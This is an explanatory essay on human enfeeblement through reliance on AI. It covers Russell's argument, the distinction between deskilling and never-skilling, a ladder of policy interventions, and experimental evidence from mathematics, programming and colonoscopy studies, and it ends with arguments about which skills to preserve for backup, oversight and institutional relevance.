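# Active intervention against human enfeeblement by AI

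## What enfeeblement is and what counts as active intervention

Enfeeblement is a society's gradual loss, through reliance on artificial intelligence, of the skills and agency that people need to run their own lives and institutions. Unlike most other worries about AI, it could arise from systems that work well, stay under human control and aren't misused. The better these systems work, the more tempting it is to rely on them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the harms AI might do, attributes enfeeblement to countless small decisions to hand over mental work, which it calls "individually rational choices". The policy question is what governments, schools, employers and professional bodies could do about it, beyond hoping that people will keep practising on their own.

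### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) starts from the fact that a civilisation survives only because each generation teaches it to the next. More than a hundred billion people have lived, and Russell estimates that they have spent about a trillion person-years on learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Writing knowledge down does not remove the need for this, because people can't use a manual to build a bridge until somebody has read and understood it.

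Capable AI changes this because machines can both hold knowledge and apply it, so bridges could be built without anyone learning engineering. Once the practical reason for learning disappears, Russell expects people to stop passing knowledge on. He expects this to be very hard to reverse, because a generation that never learned something cannot teach it. People would become like passengers on an endless cruise run by machines, as in the film *WALL-E*. Russell told CNN (2023) that losing the incentive to learn would be "another form of catastrophe".

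Russell has argued for machines that serve human preferences. Such machines might refuse to let people become enfeebled, since people do, on reflection, prefer to stay competent. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell compared such a machine to a parent who at some point stops tying the child's shoelaces. Unlike the child, however, people can redesign the machine. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that exertion is tiring, so people may well build systems "just a little more helpful" than ones that care about human vigour would choose to be.

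*Human Compatible* gives two explanations of why people would do this. Russell calls humans myopic and lazy, which suggests that they misjudge their own interests. He also calls the situation a tragedy of the commons. Any one person may see no point in spending years learning what machines already know, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. In this second explanation, the individual need not be making a mistake, because the harm comes from everyone's choices combined. An argument for intervention has to justify protecting people from themselves if it rests on the first explanation, but less so, or not at all, if it rests on the second.

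Russell illustrates enfeeblement with E. M. Forster's 1909 short story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground and a single Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. As its attendants get to know their own duties better, they understand less of their neighbours', until there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". Then the music develops a fault, the bath water stinks and the beds fail to appear. People complain but mostly get used to it. The Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and eventually everything stops. Kuno, the one rebel, admits that he has no remedy except to keep telling people he has seen the hills on the surface, and his mother concludes that he is mad.

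### Losing skills

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, as when a tenant has a chatbot write a letter to the landlord. The delegation rate is the share of tasks handed over, so a tenant who leaves eight letters in ten to the chatbot has a rate of 80 percent. Cognitive offloading is broader and much older. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term for passing mental tasks to any outside system or person, which reduces one's own engagement with them. A shopping list, for example, offloads memory. The review also notes that offloading frees mental capacity for other things. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the danger begins when repeated delegation crowds out the practice that a skill depends on. The paper discusses a comparison with satellite navigation,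 which does part of the work of finding the way for drivers.

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill one used to have. For example, a driver who once knew the city by heart may now be unable to cross it without a phone. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which one would have learned it, as when a new driver never learns to park because the car has always parked itself. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without AI. Researchers can measure it in either driver by switching off the device and watching the driver navigate or park.

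The education writer Doug Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, traces the distinction between deskilling and never-skilling to medical educators, who add a third term, mis-skilling, for picking up the AI's errors. A deskilled driver has old skills to refresh and may notice the decline, while a never-skilled driver has no earlier ability to compare with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the point to professional work, where users of AI agents may never build the foundations they need to step in when the automation fails.

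Some skills can be lost without much harm. Belshaw gives the example of long division after the arrival of the calculator. Drawing on the labour theorist Harry Braverman, Belshaw also argues that it matters whether people choose to drop a skill or management automates part of their job without asking. Early studies do find some loss of skill among AI users, but this alone does not show that anyone should prevent it.

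### Skill and agency can come apart

Agency is the ability to form one's own aims, make one's own decisions and act on them effectively. A couple who decide to move closer to a sick parent, and then move, are exercising agency, even if an app found their new flat.

People can lose agency while keeping their skills. Suppose a housing officer with twenty years' experience works in a department that introduces a system to score applications. The officer could assess any of the files and would do well on a test of unaided performance. But the department allows four minutes a file and requires a written justification only when the officer departs from the score, so in practice the score determines the decision. Conversely, a town councillor who could not add up the budget has agency without that skill if they can set its priorities, send it back and dismiss the contractor.

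*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats collective agency much as the councillor's case suggests. People need a practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they need not supervise every action. The paper uses $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, which runs from 0 to 1, for how much influence people have at a given time, and $Q_{\text{agency}}$ for the probability that they keep meaningful agency or get it back. The probability of losing it for good is therefore $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$. People in a society could have little influence at a given time and still have a fair chance of recovering it. Skill plausibly matters most for that recovery, since people who can still do the work are in a position to take it back.

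People who lose agency eventually lose skill too. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills degrade, and the less ready the operator is when it fails. After ten years of agreeing with the scores, the housing officer may no longer be able to recognize a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report* treats competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, as something agency depends on. A rule that only requires a human signature on the decision can therefore end up protecting neither skill nor agency. Requiring officers to stay in practice can still leave them with nothing to decide.

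### Why some ask for more than a change of culture

Russell's own remedy is "cultural, not technical". *Human Compatible* calls for a movement to reshape ideals and preferences towards autonomy, agency and ability, and away from self-indulgence and dependency, something like a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. Russell does not pretend that this is a small thing. It would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale", and might need the help of the machines themselves. (The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, agrees that the response must be cultural but thinks that the capacity to care is what people most risk losing.)

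Russell's own premises cast doubt on the cultural remedy. He argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that societies honour learning, through grades, accolades and Nobel prizes, mostly because they have needed it. When the need ends, the honours might decay very rapidly. If so, the cultural remedy depends on a respect for learning that AI is eroding. The commons argument also counts against the remedy, because even a person who fully shares the ideal of competence does little for humanity by studying if no one else does.

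Companies have no strong reason to fill the gap. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The point is about AI harms in general, but enfeeblement fits all three descriptions unusually well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks anonymously over three rounds. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. This pattern describes the whole list of risks, not enfeeblement specifically, and it reflects opinion about who should act without showing that action would work.

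The *International AI Safety Report* also objects that measures compelling people to work without AI could limit its benefits and would "oppose user incentives". Such measures would indeed oppose those incentives, but they would hardly be needed if users already had an incentive to do what the measures require.

Russell is closer than he seems to those who want to go further. His cultural movement comes with "radical changes in how our society works", which are hard to picture without laws and schools, and the same chapter of *Human Compatible* predicts rules against products that manipulate preferences or cause addiction. Proposals such as *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models a compulsory share of work without AI, add a specific rule that somebody would have to enforce.

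### What active intervention is

Active intervention is a deliberate measure by a government or institution that changes what people do, in order to keep their skills or agency from declining. Institutions here are bodies with authority over how people work, study or practise a profession, such as employers, schools and licensing boards. A measure counts as changing what people do only if it alters somebody's duties, options, costs or defaults, which lets it affect people who do not share its aim.

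The definition excludes exhortation, such as a minister's speech in praise of mental arithmetic; private self-discipline, such as a programmer's resolution to keep the coding assistant off on Fridays; and voluntary product features, such as a button that offers a hint instead of an answer. These may do some good, but they do little for people who would rather not make the effort, which on Russell's account means most people on an ordinary day.

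The instruments can be ordered using a model from public health, the "intervention ladder" that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, describes in its *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*. The ladder runs from monitoring and information, through defaults, incentives and disincentives, to restricting and then eliminating choice. The Council's examples include taxes on cigarettes, the removal of unhealthy ingredients from food and, at the top, the compulsory isolation of people with infectious diseases. Britain's transport department has also used the ladder for a white paper on travel, as the Council reports in *Intervention ladder informs Lords behaviour change report*. A ladder for interventions against enfeeblement needs only five steps, and the examples below are illustrations, not existing rules.

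| Instrument | Example | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sellers of study software must publish how pupils later perform unaided | Anything; the duty falls on the seller |
| Defaults and friction | A school's writing assistant asks for a first attempt before it shows its own text | Get the AI's text, after some effort |
| Subsidies and taxes | The state pays part of the cost of training juniors on work that AI could do | Anything, at a changed price |
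| Conditions on a licence | Doctors must complete a set number of cases a year without AI | Use AI the rest of the time, or give up the licence |
| Prohibition | A court may not let an AI system decide a sentence | Nothing else, within the area of the ban |

The second step resembles what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called a nudge. *Judging nudging* quotes their book, which defines a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives".

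The order is rough, since a heavy tax can constrain people more than a light licence condition, and a rule that binds a company tightly may delay its users by only a few seconds. It is also a poor guide to choosing an instrument. *Snakes and ladders*, a critique of the Nuffield scheme, argues that thinking in terms of a ladder is likely to produce bad policy decisions. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects more specifically that the scheme treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, when some interventions increase it. That objection is especially relevant to enfeeblement, because measures against it are meant to keep people able to act for themselves.

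### Three borderline cases

Suppose an education ministry pays for advertisements that urge people to write their own letters. The government is acting deliberately and for the right purpose, but the campaign falls outside the definition because it only exhorts people and changes nobody's duties, options, costs or defaults. This result is slightly uncomfortable, since campaigns do sometimes change behaviour and information is a step on the Nuffield ladder. The definition excludes urging people to value a skill but includes obliging somebody to disclose a fact, such as the pupils' unaided results in the table. Without some such distinction, active intervention would also include Russell's cultural movement, leaving no contrast between the two to examine.

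An employer's AI-free day counts as active intervention if the employer requires it and intends it to keep staff in practice. If staff can ignore it without consequence, it is only exhortation. If the employer's aim is to save on subscription fees, it is a budget cut, even though staff may get the same practice. Purposes are hard to observe from outside, but a reasonable sign is whether the employer ever checks how well people work without AI.

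The optional study mode is the hardest of the three. An AI company adds a setting in which its chatbot asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. The design is deliberate and may well help pupils learn. But the feature remains voluntary because the company's users are customers rather than its pupils or employees, and a teenager with an essay due in the morning can turn the setting off or open a competitor's product. The same software becomes part of an active intervention when a school locks the setting on for its pupils' accounts or a regulator makes it the default for every user under eighteen.

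## Whether AI use weakens skills, and for how long

Intervention against enfeeblement makes sense only if using AI weakens people's skills. That premise contains several claims, some better supported than others. There is good evidence that people do worse in the first minutes after they lose access to AI, and fairly good evidence for one version of the claim that they learn less when they study or train with it. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already had comes mostly from studies of a single medical procedure, and the results conflict. Hardly anyone has tested whether these losses last.

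Surveys don't tell us much about whether AI use weakens skills, or for how long. In a survey of 666 people (Gerlich 2025, discussed in the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. Gerlich surveyed them only once, so we can't tell whether AI weakened their thinking or whether people who dislike hard thinking use more AI. Age or schooling could also affect both AI use and critical thinking. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets the AI.

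### The first minutes without AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through fifteen increasingly hard fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. About half had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. It already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar was then removed without warning for the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their results, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a measure of giving up.

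The second experiment repeated the first with some fixes, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows the results on the final problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
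| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row almost certainly exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could get three right by asking the chatbot. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group. The comparison was therefore between nearly the whole AI group and the more able members of the control group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before introducing the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from seventeen points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Clear gaps on both measures reappeared in the reading experiment, which also had a pretest.

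The effect appears to be real, though modest on fractions. It is less clear that anybody lost a skill, since adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just worked through about a dozen problems unaided, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers, so some of the gap may reflect the control group's extra practice.

Liu and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms. People who have just watched a machine finish a task in seconds may find the same task slower and more tiring than before. They may also never find out what they can do, because they haven't had to struggle. The skipping results fit both ideas, but they also fit annoyance. Someone who has lost a useful tool without warning, and is paid the same whether or not they try, may see little reason to make an effort.

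How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65 percent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 percent right, about the same as the control group. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest, but it had only three easy questions, and people chose how to use the AI. So Liu and colleagues don't present this comparison as proof that the type of use caused the difference.

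### Learning less

A classroom experiment in Turkey gives stronger evidence about learning, because it concerned material the students were supposed to be mastering. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports the experiment, which took place in mathematics classes at a large high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, others with a version set up as a tutor, and the rest without AI. The tutor used guidance from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answers.

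KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but then scored 17 percent lower on a test taken without the chatbot. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as students who had practiced without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" and that the tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm.

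But the tutor's users ended up knowing no more than classmates who had no AI, even though they got more than twice as many practice problems right. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were doing very well.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 professional programmers two short tasks in Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

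The gap was widest on questions about debugging, meaning finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest that this is because programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to sort them out, while the typical AI user ran into only one. If people learn to find errors by making them, an assistant that prevents errors also prevents that learning. This complicates any plan in which AI writes the code and people check it, since checking is the skill that suffered most.

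Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people relied on the chatbot to write or repair their code, and quiz scores across their three patterns averaged about 33 percent. The other twelve asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, and their scores averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those of the programmers who had no AI. Each pattern included only two to seven people, and the programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Still, the result resembles what Liu and colleagues found with fractions.

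The session took about an hour, and the programmers didn't need to know Trio for a job. Shen and Tamkin had also told everybody to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to delegate, as a deadline would. They expect a larger loss from AI agents, which need even less human participation than chatbots. Their pilot studies also suggest that a ban on AI use could be hard to enforce. On one recruitment platform, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after more explicit instructions.

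Students also seem to skip practice outside experiments. Researchers used data from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. By late 2025, according to FutureEd, time spent on word problems had fallen by 31 percent among high school students and 27 percent among college students, while time on graph problems had stayed about the same. The fall was only 9 percent among middle school students, and there was almost none among fifth graders. In supervised tests, students' performance on word problems also fell relative to graph problems. The evidence is indirect because the platform did not record whether anyone used a chatbot, but a general decline in effort would have affected both kinds of problem.

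### When AI helps people learn

The case against AI in learning is less settled than these studies alone would suggest. Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues of research relevant to primary and secondary schools, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found only 52 strong enough to show cause and effect. Most of the collection consists of preprints, and much of the newer research comes from colleges. The results are mixed, and some directly conflict with the Turkish experiment.

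Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both at the end and a week later. Anand and Idan (2026) likewise found that engineering students who studied with ChatGPT for three days did better on a knowledge test than students who used other resources. In other studies reviewed by Walker and colleagues, researchers found no difference between AI tools and ordinary study materials.

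Walker and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something, and more likely to harm when they use it to produce the work. In Brazil, undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but lost the advantage on a later essay without it. The explanation fits most of the results, but Walker and colleagues caution that it is not established. Studies also differ in their tools, tasks and students, and few researchers have randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same chatbot.

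Withholding the answer doesn't always help. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave American college students either an immediate answer with an explanation or a series of hints and encouragements before the answer. Those who got the answer immediately scored higher afterwards. Both groups used AI, so this doesn't show that immediate answers are better than practice without AI. But it gives reason to doubt that every tutor that gives hints will work like the one in Turkey, whose hints were based on guidance from teachers.

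There is therefore decent evidence that people tend to learn less when AI does the work they were meant to learn from, but the claim that AI use makes people learn less is too broad. This effect is never-skilling on a small scale, since the studies measure how well people learn a topic or a software library rather than a profession. Students' own accounts are a poor guide to how much they learned, because many report a better experience with AI even when they learn no more.

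### Experts who already had the skill

Most of the evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. A common measure of skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which such a system raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

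Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a fall of 6 percent, which understates it, because the rate fell by about a fifth relative to where it started.

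The comparison was observational, however. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and no group of similar doctors went without AI over the same months. Detection may already have been declining. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and seasonal changes can also affect a comparison of one three-month period with the next. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that suggests a hypothesis without confirming it. Other researchers have found that doctors' eyes travel less over the screen when AI is marking it for them, which is a possible mechanism.

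A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth is.

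| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards was higher than their rate before, but the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for which doctor performed each examination. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the trial gave no clear evidence that using AI either trains doctors or deskills them.

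This is useful evidence against a large and permanent loss, but it doesn't refute Budzyń and colleagues. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the system, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

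The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations after AI took place on average about seventeen months later than those before it, so they might have been expected to improve. Flat results could mean that AI did no harm, or that it cancelled out some of the progress they would otherwise have made. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

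Other studies of colonoscopy tend to be reassuring but share some of these weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues, as described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and that the strongest doctors kept improving. That study ran for three years, so ordinary experience could have hidden some deskilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later performed better on measures of quality than trainees taught without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. On present evidence, deskilling among experts is a reasonable worry supported by one result, and the figure of six points alone is not enough to base a rule on.

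### Whether the loss lasts

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors without AI during a period when the same doctors were using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI had been removed entirely. Perhaps doctors become less watchful while they share the work with AI, then recover once it is no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that deskilling may disappear after AI is removed.

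Their trial can't confirm this, because during the middle phase they measured the doctors only with AI switched on. Unaided performance may have fallen in those months and then recovered, or it may never have fallen.

The other studies have short follow-ups. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and say they do not know whether the effect would persist for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task. The lasting gains in the Stanford review were measured after three days to a week, and Walker and colleagues find no evidence yet on whether AI produces long-term improvements in learning. One study in the review retested 22 programmers about a week after they had worked with either an AI assistant or a human partner. Performance fell more among those who had used the AI, but the sample is too small for this to be more than a hint.

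Longer studies do not necessarily measure lasting change. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. People who wrote with a chatbot were worse at quoting from the essays they had just written, and their brain recordings showed weaker connectivity during the task. These findings describe what people do while they write with AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model long-term decline mathematically in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but they accept that existing studies do not establish a persistent decline after the assistance ends.

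Data on job requirements cover a longer period but don't test what workers can do unaided. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) uses American data from 2011 to 2025 on the abilities, skills and knowledge that occupations require. Occupations more exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of these, although greater exposure was also associated with higher requirements for some of them. Workers will probably practise a skill less if their job stops requiring it, but they may still keep it.

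Bengio and colleagues find emerging evidence that relying on AI for mental work can harm critical thinking and memory in some contexts, and they call for more studies. They treat automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a related danger. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct mistaken AI suggestions when the correction took extra effort. They may still have been able to spot the errors, so the result is evidence about how people use their skills rather than evidence that they have lost them. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that many individual losses could add up to a failure of institutions.

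They also note that governments may find it hard to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change, and the remedy would depend on which it is. If experts regain their skills after a few days of practice, a hospital could manage with refresher sessions and a plan for system failures. If students who miss the groundwork can't easily make it up later, protecting the original learning would be more important. Liu and colleagues worry about this second case, because someone who never mastered fractions can't learn algebra.

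Researchers would have to test directly whether skills recover after people stop using AI, and how quickly. They could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, and examine both groups unaided every few months during that year. Then they could withdraw the AI and count how many examinations the first group needed to catch up, if it had fallen behind. A study of students would have to run longer. It would follow students who relied on AI in one course into the next course that builds on it, and compare them there with their classmates.

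## Which skills are worth protecting

Even if such studies found that skills stay lost, not all of them would be worth restoring. Few people with washing machines regret being unable to wash clothes well by hand. Anyone who wants to intervene therefore needs a way to choose which skills to protect. There are four main reasons to keep a skill. People may need it when AI fails (backup), to correct AI that is running (oversight), or to govern their own lives (autonomy), or using it may be part of living well (flourishing). These reasons often favour different skills, and sometimes different people need to keep them.

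### Why many lost skills don't matter

Many skills are only a means to an end. Fricker (2021), in *Should We Worry About Silicone Chip Technology De-Skilling Us?*, calls these "mere drudgery" and sees no loss of well-being when machines take them over. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that people usually welcome the reduced effort and greater reliability of tools such as calculators and satellite navigation. Even Ferdman (2025), a critic of AI, accepts in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that skills have always become obsolete and that losing one can free time for others. The fear that technology will weaken people's abilities is also as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories.

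Optimists' favorite precedent is the calculator, which many people feared would destroy numeracy. Schools moved their attention from hand computation to number sense, a feel for quantities, and numeracy did not collapse. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) accepts this history but argues that it went well under two conditions. Pupils learned the basics before the calculator took over, and the calculator could do only a narrow part of the work. It couldn't set up a problem, construct a proof or explain a result, so students still had to learn those skills. Generative AI offers plausible work at every level, and a novice often can't tell when it is wrong. The precedent therefore gives little assurance about AI, though Osano adds that this does not prove the pessimists right.

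It still seems reasonable to presume that a lost skill is no great loss until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise.

### Backup

The most practical reason is insurance:

1. AI systems that people rely on will sometimes fail or become unavailable.
2. Some of their work can't wait until they are running again.
3. People can do that work in time only if they already have the skill.
4. So enough people should keep the skill in working order.

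This argument supports protecting skills that are needed urgently in an emergency and are slow to relearn. A hospital can't postpone emergency surgery for a month the way a publisher can postpone a translation. The argument also implies that only enough people need to keep these skills, much as a town needs firefighters without needing everyone to be one.

Organisations may not keep enough people in practice, even if they plan sensibly. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Let $K$ be the skill of the staff, $G_w$ the precision of the checker while it works, and $m_w$ the probability that an error gets past both. The central condition is

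$$\frac{\partial^2 m_w}{\partial K \, \partial G_w} > 0.$$

More skill makes a miss less likely, but it helps less when the checker is better. An organisation that balances the cost of practice against the cost of errors will therefore tend to pay for less practice as its checker improves. The managers in the model foresee the resulting loss of skill and accept it, so it can happen without complacency.

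A numerical illustration by Gan and Gan shows how a better tool can leave an organisation less prepared to lose it. An organisation with the least informative checker finds 86.8 percent of errors while its checker is running. A second organisation, with the best checker, finds 99.3 percent but stops routine practice altogether. When the checker first fails, the second organisation's staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent in the first. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because the second organisation's staff start rebuilding their skill at once. These figures follow from assumed values and don't describe a real workplace.

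A promise to retrain people during the emergency isn't enough. Suppose new training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period. An organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must then start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372 units.

Human skill is only one way to get work done during an outage, which weakens the argument for preserving it as a backup. A second system from another supplier might also work, as might a cruder procedure. In Gan and Gan's example of a cruder procedure, if the organisation with the best checker tolerates false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, its staff catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of the outage, with no more skill than before. A second system is not a complete answer, since a power cut or a shared flaw could disable both systems. Even so, keeping people in practice is worthwhile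 only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the resources it takes, and fewer skills will pass that test as AI becomes more reliable.

### Oversight

A system can also go wrong without stopping, in which case nobody knows that it is time to call on the backup. The argument from oversight covers this case:

1. A running AI system can make errors or pursue aims that people don't want.
2. To correct it, somebody has to recognise the problem without relying on the system's own account.
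3. That takes the ability to do the work, or at least to judge it.
4. People lose this ability, or never gain it, if AI does all the work.
5. So a society that wants to direct its AI systems must keep the ability alive.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, calls the conflict between using AI and keeping the expertise to oversee it "a central dilemma". Gan and Gan point out that the European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems but does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

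How much skill an overseer needs depends on the task. Osano separates easy, bounded checks from checks that require nearly as much competence as doing the work. A student can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, even without knowing how to find one. But the student would need to know almost as much as the person who built an epidemic model to judge whether its assumptions are sensible. The argument from oversight is therefore strongest where errors are serious and checking is about as hard as doing the work.

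The main evidence against it is that human overseers often fail. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) also warns that a person "in the loop" may be unable to intervene, as in high-frequency trading, which is too fast for any human.

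These failures show that skill isn't enough, since an overseer also needs time, information and authority. An unskilled overseer might still do worse. But if no amount of practice would let a person keep up with a system, the need for oversight is no reason to keep practising.

It is also unclear which skills an overseer needs. Wood and Rebera think that people can responsibly use a system they don't fully understand if they have good practical judgment and know enough about what it does. In their main example, a military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss a moral reason not to attack. If they are right, armies and hospitals could stop maintaining some technical skills and train judgment instead.

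Pessimists reply that judgment grows out of doing the work. As Osano describes this view, a student can't find the error in a derivation without having absorbed what a correct one looks like. In the programming experiment described earlier, AI users fell furthest behind on questions about debugging, which fits this view, but the experiment lasted only about an hour. Osano leaves open whether judgment must depend on doing the work or does so only because of how people have taught mathematics. If people can learn judgment directly, overseers may need to keep few technical skills. Otherwise, they may have to keep doing much of the routine work that AI does best.

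### Whether institutions would still need people

Oversight is only one of the things that keep institutions useful to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, this dependence disappears and deliberate steering also becomes harder.

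Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing example is the rentier state, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue. It depends less on taxing its citizens, so it can give them less attention. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It might also spend less on schools, since states expanded public education partly because they needed capable workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to cut back on training even earlier, because there is little point in preparing for work that a machine will probably soon do. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

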